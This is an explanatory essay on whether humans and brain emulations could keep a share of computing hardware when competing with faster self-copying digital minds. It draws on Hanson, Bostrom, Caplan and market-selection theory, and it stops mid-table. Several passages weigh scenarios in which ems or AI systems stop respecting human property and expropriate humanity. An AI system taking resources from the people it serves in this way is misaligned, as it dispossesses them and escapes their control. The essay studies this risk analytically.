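# Could slow human-descended minds keep a share of computation under competitive selection?

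## What it means to be slow, to be outcompeted and to keep a share

An open problem in the economics and philosophy of the long-term future is whether selection would leave human-descended minds any lasting fraction of the hardware that runs minds if they had to compete with faster digital agents. A human-descended mind is a biological human, an emulation of one, or a later mind that keeps recognisably human traits and values through copying or gradual change. An emulation, or em (an "upload" in older texts), is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Fast competitors are agents or lineages that copy themselves, adapt or accumulate resources faster than human-descended minds do. Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster come to make up more of the total.

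Suppose the people of a small town live off shares in a data-centre company and pay to run a few hundred emulations of dead relatives. On the same power grid, a lineage of trading programs runs on its own machines. The programs work continuously and spend every surplus on more machines to run more copies of themselves. The townspeople spend most of their dividends on living expenses. Nobody steals anything. How much of the hardware does the town still own a century later?

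Digital minds compete for computation because they need it as a person needs food, housing and a body. With more hardware, a mind can run more copies of itself or run faster. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so they would also compete for electricity and places to put the machines. Biological people could live without the hardware, but they want some of the same land and energy, and they can buy hardware with their savings. A group's share of computation is therefore the fraction it controls of all computing hardware, or of the wealth that buys it.

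### How far brain emulation has got

As of late 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most complete work on a complex animal is on the fruit fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it was missing. The distinction affects how shares are counted, because hardware that runs simulations of people does not obviously count as a share held by human-descended minds.

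In September 2026 a consortium published the wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map, the largest of a whole brain so far, covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Six months earlier the company Eon Systems had connected a model built on an older fly map, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated body that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists the model's simplifications and omissions. The neurons are simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A handful of output neurons steer the body,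 and separately trained controllers produce the walking movements.

After a run of online demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games, Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." A connectome gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of a connection, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess or fit these.

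The gaps are far wider for the human brain. The largest piece mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and by 2025 proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Processing power is a smaller obstacle. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain requires around 10^14 operations per second, which a single top-end chip can manage, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that reaches 100 trillion synapses, roughly human scale, on the LineShine supercomputer, but nobody has a human wiring map to load into it.

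The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced on 2 November 2026 will be a simulation under the definitions above, not an emulation. It will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse-grained twin of the mouse brain as feasible within five years, and the Allen Institute says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

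Hanson assumed that emulations would come first, before other AI was halfway to human-level ability. That order now looks unlikely. AI agents that anyone with the hardware can copy are already at work, while emulation has only got as far as an incomplete model of a fly. Unless AI greatly speeds up the neuroscience, the slow minds will at first all be biological people, who have property but can't speed up their thinking.

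### Four kinds of speed

The word "fast" covers at least four things, and they can come apart.

Clock speed is how much subjective time a mind lives through per unit of calendar time. Hanson calls an emulation (em) running at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em. It would live through a year in just under nine hours, while a milli-em, at a thousandth of human speed, would need a thousand years. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. One kilo-em then costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed, and an owner with a fixed stock of hardware gets the same amount of thinking from either. The kilo-em is worth more when each step depends on the last, as in a negotiation or a race to repair a fault. But Hanson considers it a myth that faster minds would raise economic growth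 much just by being faster.

Copying speed is how quickly one mind becomes many. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) points out that a copied upload is an adult from the start, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. But each copy needs hardware to run on. If a mind makes a thousand copies of itself on one machine, each gets a thousandth of the machine, and the lineage owns no more than it did before. Bostrom argues that unrestrained copying grows faster than the economy and drives average income down until nobody can afford to copy often. The lineage with the most members therefore need not be the richest. Copying adds to a lineage's share when the copies earn more than they cost, which is why it matters so much in Hanson's emulation economy, where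 factories can produce workers as fast as any other kind of capital.

Speed of adaptation is how quickly a lineage changes its own make-up to suit its circumstances. Hanson's ems hardly change, because he assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to make more than a limited set of tweaks. Bostrom, by contrast, imagines uploads that stop doing their own arithmetic, then hire a language module, and finally pay a certified "executive-module" to run their affairs. Uploads that prefer to keep these abilities, like people who grow their own vegetables, lose ground. If Bostrom is right, a slow lineage could keep its hardware by adapting and still fail the test, because whatever held the hardware by the end would no longer be recognisably human.

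The last kind is growth of wealth, the rate at which a group's holdings grow after it has paid for its upkeep and pleasures. Of the four, only this sets the share directly. A mind that thinks slowly and saves most of its income can outgrow one that thinks quickly and spends everything. Clock speed, copying and adaptation matter to the extent that they make the fast group's wealth grow faster than the slow group's. Most of the disagreement is about how much they do this, and whether slow owners could earn the same returns by investing in what the fast ones do.

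### How a gap in growth rates becomes a share

Let the slow group hold H, growing at rate h, and let everyone else hold F, growing at rate f. The slow group's share is

H / (H + F).

With continuous growth, H after t years is its starting value times e^(ht), and F is its starting value times e^(ft). The ratio H/F is therefore its starting value times e^(−(f−h)t). How fast it shrinks depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so a slow group growing at 2% a year against 3% loses share as fast as one growing at 20% against 21%.

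Here is the case of 2% against 3%, starting from equal holdings:

| Years | H/F | Slow share | H, as a multiple of its start | F, as a multiple of its start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 27% | 7.4 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 12% | 55 | 400 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 4.7% | 400 | 8,100 |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 0.67% | 22,000 | 3.3 million |

If the slow group starts with half of everything and its holdings grow one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, its share falls to about a quarter after a century and to under 1% after 500 years. Its own holdings still grow 22,000-fold over those 500 years.

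The share S changes at the rate dS/dt = −(f−h)S(1−S). Biologists use an equation of the same form for a gene variant that selection is removing from a population, with the difference in fitness in place of f−h. So selection in this sense can happen without anyone dying, as long as one group grows at a faster rate than another.

If the gap varies over time, the slow group's share depends on the gap's running total. A gap of ten points for 50 years reduces the share as much as a gap of one point for 500. If the gap closes for good, the slow group is left with the share it has by then. The share falls to zero only if the running total grows without limit. This matters because exponential growth in hardware cannot last. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, at about t². Once total resources have almost stopped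 growing, the slow group's share can fall much further only if its own holdings shrink, through sale, overspending, taxation or theft. A short period of very fast growth could still determine most of the outcome before then. If the fast group's wealth doubled every month for a year while the slow group's stood still, a share of one half would fall to about 0.02%.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

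Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". In the first, which is the usual outcome in evolution, the more efficient type gradually takes over the resources of the less efficient type until the less efficient type goes extinct. In the second, the losers are diluted, like a shareholder when a company keeps issuing new stock to other people. They survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of the wealth. In the formula, extinction requires h to be negative for long enough to use up H, while dilution requires only that h be less than f.

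The losers he has in mind are eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. He doubts that they could prevent expropriation in the long run, but thinks dilution would be a disaster even if they could, because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity". The winners would take over space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to better use. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, and the agents could also claim some new territory until the more efficient colonisers had taken the rest.

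The opposite view is that a small share of a vast total may be enough. Hanson's biological humans own little of the em economy and "live comfortably on the margins" of it. Bostrom allows for this possibility later in the same paper, where he writes that the aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. He adds that competitors who reduce their fraction, such as property-owning robots without feelings, could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total by enough.

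These two positions are compatible because they apply to different sources of the fast group's wealth. If the fast agents build things that would not otherwise exist, and the slow group's holdings grow faster because of it, then the slow group is better off with 0.67% of the result than with half of a much smaller world. If the fast agents are racing for a fixed stock of matter and energy, each unit they take is one the slow group might have had. The slow group's money can still grow in this second case. Suppose H and F in the table are sums of money, and both groups are bidding for a fixed supply of hardware. After 500 years the slow group has 22,000 times as much money as it started with, but about a seventy-fifth of the machines.

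A comfortable margin may also not last long. Hanson warns that a slow em in retirement, like a naturally slow human, can expect to live only as long as the em civilisation around it stays stable. His rough extrapolation from earlier eras gives the whole em era a year or two of calendar time, which a kilo-em would experience as a thousand years or more. A biological human who was living well on a small share when the era began would be only a year or two older when it ended, and would then depend on whatever came next to keep respecting their claim to that share.

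## Economic theory: Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson outlined this economy in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), more than twenty years before *The Age of Em*. In the paper, emulation arrives before other human-level AI because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine. Hanson then asks what one worker would do.

### The contract lawyer

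In Hanson's example, an em who works as a contract lawyer doesn't mind whether there are more of her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her painting, spouse and job, and the copy would have to start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she judges that the copy's life would be worth living, which depends mostly on what the copy could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist, so nobody would need to give it anything.

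Suppose, using invented figures, that a copy's loan repayments and power come to $10,000 a year, that the lawyer wouldn't want a copy to live on less than another $10,000, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. She agrees to a copy. One more lawyer hardly changes the wage, so she and her copies keep agreeing to more, until there are so many contract lawyers that the wage falls to $20,000. Then a second em arrives who is content with $2,000 on top of costs, and he and his copies keep multiplying until the wage falls to $12,000. By then the first lawyer has stopped making copies, most of the world's contract lawyers are copies of the second em, and human lawyers have left the trade because they can't live on that wage.

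Wages collapse even if only a few ems reason like this, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Hanson allows for some limits on this collapse. Early ems may lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'. A huge family of copies may be short of new ideas. It may also limit its own numbers to recover what it spent on training, much as software companies charge more than a download costs them. But a trade that no em has learned is safe only for a while, because a copy can borrow to pay for training too.

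Wages stop falling when no capable em will make copies for less, or when lower wages would not cover a worker's upkeep. Hanson expects ems' standards to drop before upkeep becomes the limit, because those willing to accept less soon make up most of the workforce. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people with modest demands, who are the most likely to repay. He doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible, though. An em that copies itself excessively because it likes the company gains in numbers at first, but falls behind in wealth and eventually in numbers too. The most successful lineages are those that get the best long-term return on everything they buy, including copies and leisure.

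In Hanson's scenario, people who never copy themselves lose their wages but keep their property. He argues that most of them would get richer, provided that they own a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, and that ems spend enough of their wages on loan repayments. The law would have to let lenders protect themselves against borrowers who can copy themselves, for instance by refusing credit to any em whose family of copies includes a deliberate defaulter. People whose main asset is their ability to work would have to trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund before wages fell.

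Hanson says that people who don't want to be among the highly copied should get used to having descendants who hold a declining fraction of total wealth and population, and to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage".

Non-copiers who lend at the market rate earn the same return as any other lender, but two parts of the argument could explain why their fraction would still decline. While wages are still high, a copy earns far more than its loan costs, and the copy's lineage keeps the difference. Later, when wages are near the floor, most of that gain is gone, but the surviving ems have given up any spending that doesn't pay for itself, while the non-copiers still buy paintings and take holidays. On this reasoning, a non-copier who invested early and lived as frugally as the ems might lose little of their fraction. Hanson doesn't estimate how fast the fraction would decline.

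### Wages tied to the price of computers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the same idea into a standard model of economic growth. The model covers any machine that can do a person's job, whether or not it is an em:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is the economy's rate of output. A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. The important step is L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. Adding them treats machine workers as perfect substitutes for human ones.

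While computers are expensive, nobody uses them as workers, so U is zero. The competitive wage is then αY/H, which rises whenever output per person rises.

Eventually a machine worker costs less than its work is worth, and investors start buying. An investor who holds one for a year gives up the interest on its price, and also loses money as equally good machines get cheaper. Investors go on adding machines until the wage only just covers both:

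wage = (I + d) × P

Here P is the price of the computer, I is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. A person in the same job earns the same wage. If I and d hold steady, the wage is a fixed multiple of the computer's price. If that price halves every two years, the wage does too, and after 20 years it is about a thousandth of what it was. More demand for labour doesn't help the human worker, because investors respond by building more machines.

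Hanson then works through an example with figures he considers conservative: α = .25, β = .5, γ = .02, a population growing at 1.5% a year, technology improving at 1%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes d about 35% a year. Output then grows at

(1% + α × 1.5% + γ × 35%) / (1 − β − γ) = 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do every human job, the 0.25 for labour moves to computers. Population growth drops out of the sum, γ becomes 0.27, and the same formula gives 45%. The table also includes a case from Hanson in which some jobs stay exclusively human.

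| Jobs that only humans do | Exponent on human labour | Exponent on computers | Growth a year | Output doubles in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All those they do now | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| A few | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| None | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth speeds up because a quarter of the economy's inputs used to grow only as fast as the human population, and factories can now build those inputs with equipment that gets cheaper every year. With output rising 45% a year and wages falling 35%, the machine workforce has to grow about 80% a year, so output per worker falls as fast as wages.

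People with a salary and no savings might not have long to become investors. Hanson gives an example, in a version of the model where computers take over one type of job after another, in which computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

Hanson meant the numbers as an illustration. He defended such fast growth partly with an extrapolation from economic history. Its median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed and world output still takes decades to double. The result about wages doesn't depend on the timing, but it does require that machines be perfect substitutes and that investors be free to build as many as they like.

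### The fraction that humans are assumed to keep

Hanson writes that income per person could rise rapidly while wages collapse, "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital", either by owning the machines outright or by collecting on their debts. This condition is an assumption, because the production equation has no term for ownership and the spending equation only divides the economy's total output between consumption and new capital of each type. A variation on the model about how much people choose to work does include an ownership term, but there Hanson assumes a person who owns a constant fraction of total output.

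A second assumption makes the gap harder to notice. Hanson needs a steady interest rate, and suggests there would be one if, for example, all investors were equally patient and each consumed a constant fraction of total output. Investors who behave alike keep their initial shares, so this assumption rules out the differences in saving that could shrink the human share.

People could also get richer without meeting this condition. With output growing at 45% a year and population at 1.5%, a constant human fraction would raise income per person by 43.5% a year. If the fraction shrank by 10% a year, income per person would still grow by 33.5%. After ten years, people would be about 28 times as rich, with 37% of their original fraction. The model is compatible with a constant fraction, a shrinking one, or humans losing everything.

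Wages rise with total output again if there are jobs that only humans can do. Hanson's example is serving customers who value the status of being waited on by a real person. But he assumes that the demand for such services comes from people who consume a constant fraction of total output, which they can do only if they have kept their share of the wealth. If they lose that share, the demand disappears too, unless the machines or their owners also want to be served by humans.

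In *The Age of Em*, Hanson no longer assumes that humans hold a constant fraction of wealth. He expects their fraction to fall while their total wealth rises fast. He also expects almost all wages to drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities, once engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Even rare talent would earn little extra. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) on Econlib, Hanson explains that firms can copy a skilled em as easily as any other, so they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

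In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original human. In the chapter *Variations*, he expects the top clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital through better tweaks, luck, and a growing record of which clan is best at what. If wages were a few times the cost of hardware, a clan could save some of them, which is one way for capital to move from biological humans to ems.

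But ems are also human-descended minds, so the human-descended share of computation in Hanson's world stays close to 100%. Almost all the hardware ends up running the descendants of about a thousand people, while biological people and the lineages of those whose minds weren't in demand for mass copying lose out.

### Paying for speed

An em can also get by on less by thinking more slowly. The saving eventually runs out, as Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), because a slower em needs less computing power but roughly the same amount of memory to hold the contents of a brain. At ordinary speeds computing is nearly the whole bill, and an em that slows down by half saves almost half its costs. At very low speeds memory is nearly the whole bill, and slowing down further saves nothing worth having. The base speed is where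 the two costs are about equal. In symbols,

cost = R × (s + b)

where R is the cost of the computing for one em at human speed, s is the em's speed as a multiple of human speed, and b is the base speed.

In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson derives the upper end of the cheap range from the speed of electronics. He notes that signals travel along neurons at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and along circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster than that. Even a program that needed 10,000 switching cycles to simulate one neuron firing would run a million times faster than the brain. Cost could stay nearly proportional to speed up to that point, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough.

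Few ems would run that fast. Hanson puts the typical speed at about 1,000 times human, to within a factor of four. He expects the economy to double about once a month, and an em at 1,000 times human speed would experience that month as 83 years, enough for a working life. A much slower em's job would change before its career was over. Running much faster would make communication harder, because even at 1,000 times human speed two ems have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay, and faster ones have to be closer still. Managers and programmers would run faster than most.

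Hanson's *The Ghosts Of Em* gives a base speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. For the lower end, Hanson used Grace's figures for the brain's memory and computing. The range covers eight orders of magnitude, so the middle value is only a rough guide. The estimate depends on the ratio of storage prices to computing prices, which apparently hasn't changed much in four decades.

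### Cheap to keep, easy to ignore

The base speed also gives the cost of storing a mind without running it. That cost is b × R, or at the middle estimate a ten-billionth of the cost of running the mind at human speed. If running an em at human speed cost a million dollars a year, storing it would cost a hundredth of a cent a year. The table gives the storage cost for eight billion people, roughly everyone alive.

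| Base speed (fraction of human speed) | Storing eight billion minds costs as much as running this many ems at human speed | Calendar time for one second of thought at base speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One millionth (highest estimate) | 8,000 | 12 days |
| One ten-billionth (middle) | 0.8 | 317 years |
| One hundred-trillionth (lowest) | 0.00008 | 3 million years |

At the middle estimate, storing all of humanity would cost less than running one em at human speed. Running all eight billion people at base speed would double the total, to the cost of 1.6 such ems. The highest estimate for storage equals the cost of running eight typical ems, each at 1,000 times human speed. These figures leave out scanning, guarding and moving the data to new machines as old ones fail, which could easily cost more than the storage. They still suggest that a very small charitable fund or tax could keep everyone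 in existence.

In an economy with a billion typical ems, the eight billion at base speed would use less than two trillionths of the hardware. Grace calculates that an em at the middle base speed would have experienced about a year if it had been running since the beginning of the universe. If the em economy lasted 1,000 years, that em would experience about three seconds.

A slow mind can own more hardware than it runs on. An em that costs almost nothing to run could reinvest nearly all its income, and in principle it might keep its share of computation. But it would be too slow to manage the investments itself. If a trustee started stealing from it, a mind at the middle base speed would need three centuries of calendar time to think about the theft for one subjective second. Its share would depend entirely on the honesty of faster agents, or on rules they chose to keep.

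Most retired ems would run much faster than that. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that an em can work usefully for perhaps a subjective century before it has to retire to a slower speed. In *The Ghosts Of Em* he compares these retirees to ghosts. They answer slowly, are set in their ways, and have less wealth and influence than working ems. They may spend their time watching and judging the workers, who can see them only by choosing a special view. Working ems can talk to ghosts with some trouble, but ghosts make poor allies, so it is usually wise to ignore them.

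An em whose career and investments go badly can keep cutting its costs by slowing down. The middle base speed is one ten-trillionth of the typical speed. Each time the em slows down, its share of the hardware shrinks without anyone killing it, until only storage is left to cut. Biological humans can't do this because their bodies need the same food however little they think, so the option is open only to people who have already become ems.

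### Caplan's objections

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, set out ten objections in a second Econlib review (2016), including one to the word "marginalized". He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised, even if they never ran a company. In his view, humans in the em economy would be fabulously rich and "ultimately in charge", and the robots would dominate them no more than a firm's workers dominate its shareholders.

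Hanson concedes much of this in his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*. He writes that humans "could for a while own most of the em world" and decide how to spend its spare resources. He says he chose the word because people at his talks disliked the idea of humans no longer being at the centre of the action. Caplan replied that such worries are silly, since nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. But Hanson had already questioned the comparison in a comment under the review, asking how much control stockholders really have over public firms.

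They disagree more sharply about the share itself. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson defends the book's estimate that the fraction of income controlled by humans slowly falls. He quotes Caplan's answer that "humans hold 100% of wealth regardless". Caplan argues that ems would own nothing because investors would copy the most docile workaholics and keep them as slaves. He had earlier agreed more with Hanson in *What the Future Holds*, which has the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought that people could go on getting richer as their numbers grew, while Thomas Malthus thought that population growth would keep wages near subsistence. Caplan's humans live well because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages.

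Caplan and Hanson disagree about how much depends on whether ems are docile. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes Caplan as saying that everything depends on which people investors copy, and that no standard theory predicts which. Hanson answers that low wages and fast growth follow from cheap copying, whatever the personalities involved. He also thinks the most productive people are nothing like robots. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and lowered his estimate of how much of it was wrong from 90% to 80%. Hanson went through the same judgements and put the figure at 63%.

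Hanson seems to be right about wages. An owner has to pay for a slave's hardware and power, and a free em near subsistence earns little more than those cost, so Hanson says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Caplan has a point about shares. A small surplus per em, saved by trillions of ems over thousands of subjective years, could buy a lot of capital. If the law forbids ems to own anything, all of that capital goes to the humans who own them.

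Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans alone as people today leave retirees alone, partly because ems and humans would rely on the same laws. Caplan's strongest argument against this is that even a small risk of theft per generation would add up quickly, because ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be 18%, or 33% over two years. This is still very high for a risk that looks negligible to each generation. But the calculation assumes the risk is independent and the same for each generation, and a custom that has lasted for 50 generations may be safer than a new one.

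Hanson answered only that "a reasonable hope" is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan pressed him on whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* adds that the risk would probably rise with time, because after a few of their own generations the ems would have a separate identity and few social ties to humans, who would still own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

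Caplan argues that humans keep everything if ems are obedient property, but may lose everything within a year or two if ems are psychologically human. He expects docile ems, so he doesn't expect humans to lose everything. Hanson's slow decline in the human share requires ems that are independent enough to own and accumulate capital, yet content to leave rich, idle humans alone for thousands of subjective years.

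They also disagree about growth, which affects how well off humans would be as their share fell. If output doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold, and humans whose share fell to a hundredth of its original size would still be about 40 times richer. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, because of zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks. In his rejoinder, he calls odds of one in a million generous for monthly doubling. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. If Caplan is right, growth would do little to make up for a lost share. The loss would probably also be slower, since ems couldn't multiply faster than factories could build hardware for them.

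### When AI arrives before emulation

Hanson's scenario needs ems to arrive while human minds are still the best workers available. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI was available at competitive hardware costs, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer apply. If such AI arrives before ems, human minds may no longer be the best workers by the time ems exist. Hanson still presented the scenario in 2026, in a talk with the same title as his book at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

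The growth model still holds when the order changes. U stands for any machine that can replace a worker, so wages fall with computer prices whether the machine runs a copied lawyer or a program trained on contracts. But the program doesn't depend on the lawyer's judgment that a copy's life is worth living, which held wages up until someone with lower standards agreed to be copied. A company that runs a legal AI doesn't need anyone's permission to start another copy, and will do so as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run.

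AI that isn't emulation is also more likely to begin as property. Hanson remarked in 1994 that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, which would leave little reason to work. This is close to Caplan's world, in which all the income goes to human owners. The human share then depends on whether the machines stay loyal and whether the law lets machines, or companies that no human really controls, own property. Even if the human share were large, people with no stake in anything would have lost their wages and gained nothing.

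But a failure would be worse. When ems outcompete biological people, the hardware still runs minds that remember a human childhood. If programs with no human original take over the hardware, human-descended minds as a whole lose their share, and ems that arrive later start out poor. Hanson has argued that late ems would still find plenty of work, because they could run on the same hardware as other software and the brain's software would long remain better at some tasks. The cheaper competing software is by then, the less those jobs would pay.

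Hanson's practical advice is the same whether uploads or AI comes first. In a footnote to the 1994 article, he recommends preparing for AI as one would for uploads, by moving one's wealth out of future wages and into a broad mix of assets before wages fall.

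## Economic theory: who ends up owning the wealth

Hanson's growth model assumes that people keep a constant fraction of capital. They would if all owners earned the same return and reinvested all of it, because everyone's holdings would then grow at the same rate. An owner with 1% of the world's capital on the day machines take over all useful work would still have 1% a thousand years later, without having done any work.

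Owners who spend a larger fraction of their returns fall behind, and in the long run those who spend the smallest fraction own nearly everything. Shares of wealth then stop changing, because the only owners left are equally patient.

For thousands of years, some people have cared about the distant future, but their savings haven't taken over the economy so far. One reason is that the most valuable resource has always been people, and nobody can own the next generation. A rich family can pay for a school, but it doesn't collect the pupils' wages, and it can't count on its own heirs to share its goals. In contrast, whoever builds a machine can own it and everything it makes.

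*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives a second reason. Capital used to need workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. Once machines can do the workers' jobs too, this no longer happens. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change happened, or to their heirs, and among them, to those who save the most and invest for the long run.

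Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which inequality would level off instead: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. Even then, they suggest, it would level off at a Gini coefficient for income of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 is equality and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel are writing about rich and poor people, but a slow group would need the same four conditions to hold its share against a fast one. Taxes and shocks such as theft depend on law and force, and a separate body of theory covers saving and returns.

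### Patience and accuracy

Economists have long argued that markets weed out bad investors, and Milton Friedman compared the process to natural selection in 1953. *The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker, 2016) reports that nobody knew reasonably general conditions under which this was true until Alvaro Sandroni published a set of theorems in 2000. Sandroni showed that if investors are equally patient and at least one eventually predicts accurately, the accurate predictors survive and everyone else's wealth goes to zero, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

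Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, which means that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In such an economy, only people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives. The survival index, from *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), combines these in one number. It is easy to derive for investors with logarithmic utility, who get the same added satisfaction from every doubling of their spending.

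Each year one of several events happens, and event s has a true probability q_s. For every event the market sells a claim that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A logarithmic investor spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth and invests the rest. Here β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to next year compared with this year. She splits the invested money in proportion to her beliefs, so if she thinks that rain has a 30% chance, she puts 30% of it on rain. If she gives event s a probability of p_s and the claim costs π_s, then after event s

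new wealth = β × (p_s / π_s) × old wealth.

A rival pays the same prices, so they cancel when one investor's wealth is divided by the other's. Over many years each event happens about as often as its true probability implies. The logarithm of investor A's wealth divided by investor B's therefore changes each year, on average, by

(log β_A − I_A) − (log β_B − I_B), where I = Σ q_s log(q_s / p_s).

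I is the relative entropy of the investor's beliefs from the truth, which is zero if she has every probability right and positive otherwise. Each bracket is one investor's survival index, and the ratio of two investors' wealth grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between their indices. The investor with the highest index ends up with nearly all the wealth. If the economy is limited in size, the others' spending also goes to zero, which is closer to Bostrom's extinction than to his dilution.

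Suppose the events are the two sides of a fair coin. If an investor thinks heads has a 60% chance, her beliefs have a relative entropy of 0.020, so her mistake costs her about as much as spending an extra 2% of her wealth each year. If she thinks it has a 51% chance, the cost is only 0.02%. Patience can make up for error, so an investor who gives heads a 60% chance and spends 0.5% a year will outlast one who knows the coin is fair and spends 3%. Prices then stay wrong forever, because they reflect the winner's beliefs.

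An investor pays these costs on every bet. One who bet on 51% every day instead of every year would lose about 7% a year relative to one who knew the odds. A slow investor therefore loses a lot by trading often against better-informed opponents, even if each mistake is tiny.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies investors who learn the odds as they go. After T rounds, the log wealth of an investor who estimates a single unknown probability from scratch is about ½ log T behind that of an investor who knew it from the start. Her relative wealth shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so after 10,000 rounds she has about a hundredth of the relative wealth she started with. This decline is much slower than exponential, but her relative wealth still approaches zero. If she had begun with a short list of possible odds that included the true ones, she would have lost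 only a limited amount and survived.

Sudden change is more dangerous. An investor who updates her beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule may have almost ruled out a possibility by the time it comes true. Easley and colleagues show that a single such change can make her fall behind exponentially, because she needs about as much new evidence to take that possibility seriously again as she once had against it. They fix this by never letting the weight on any possibility get too close to zero. Slow owners who have learned only from a human economy would need a similar precaution when faster agents start to change it.

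### What a fast clock does to patience

Suppose two minds have logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, and both discount the future by 1% per subjective year. One runs at human speed and the other at 1,000 times human speed. The fast mind applies that discount 1,000 times in a calendar year, so its discount factor for the year is about 0.00005, compared with 0.99 for the slow mind.

| | Human speed | 1,000 times human speed |
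| --- | --- | --- |
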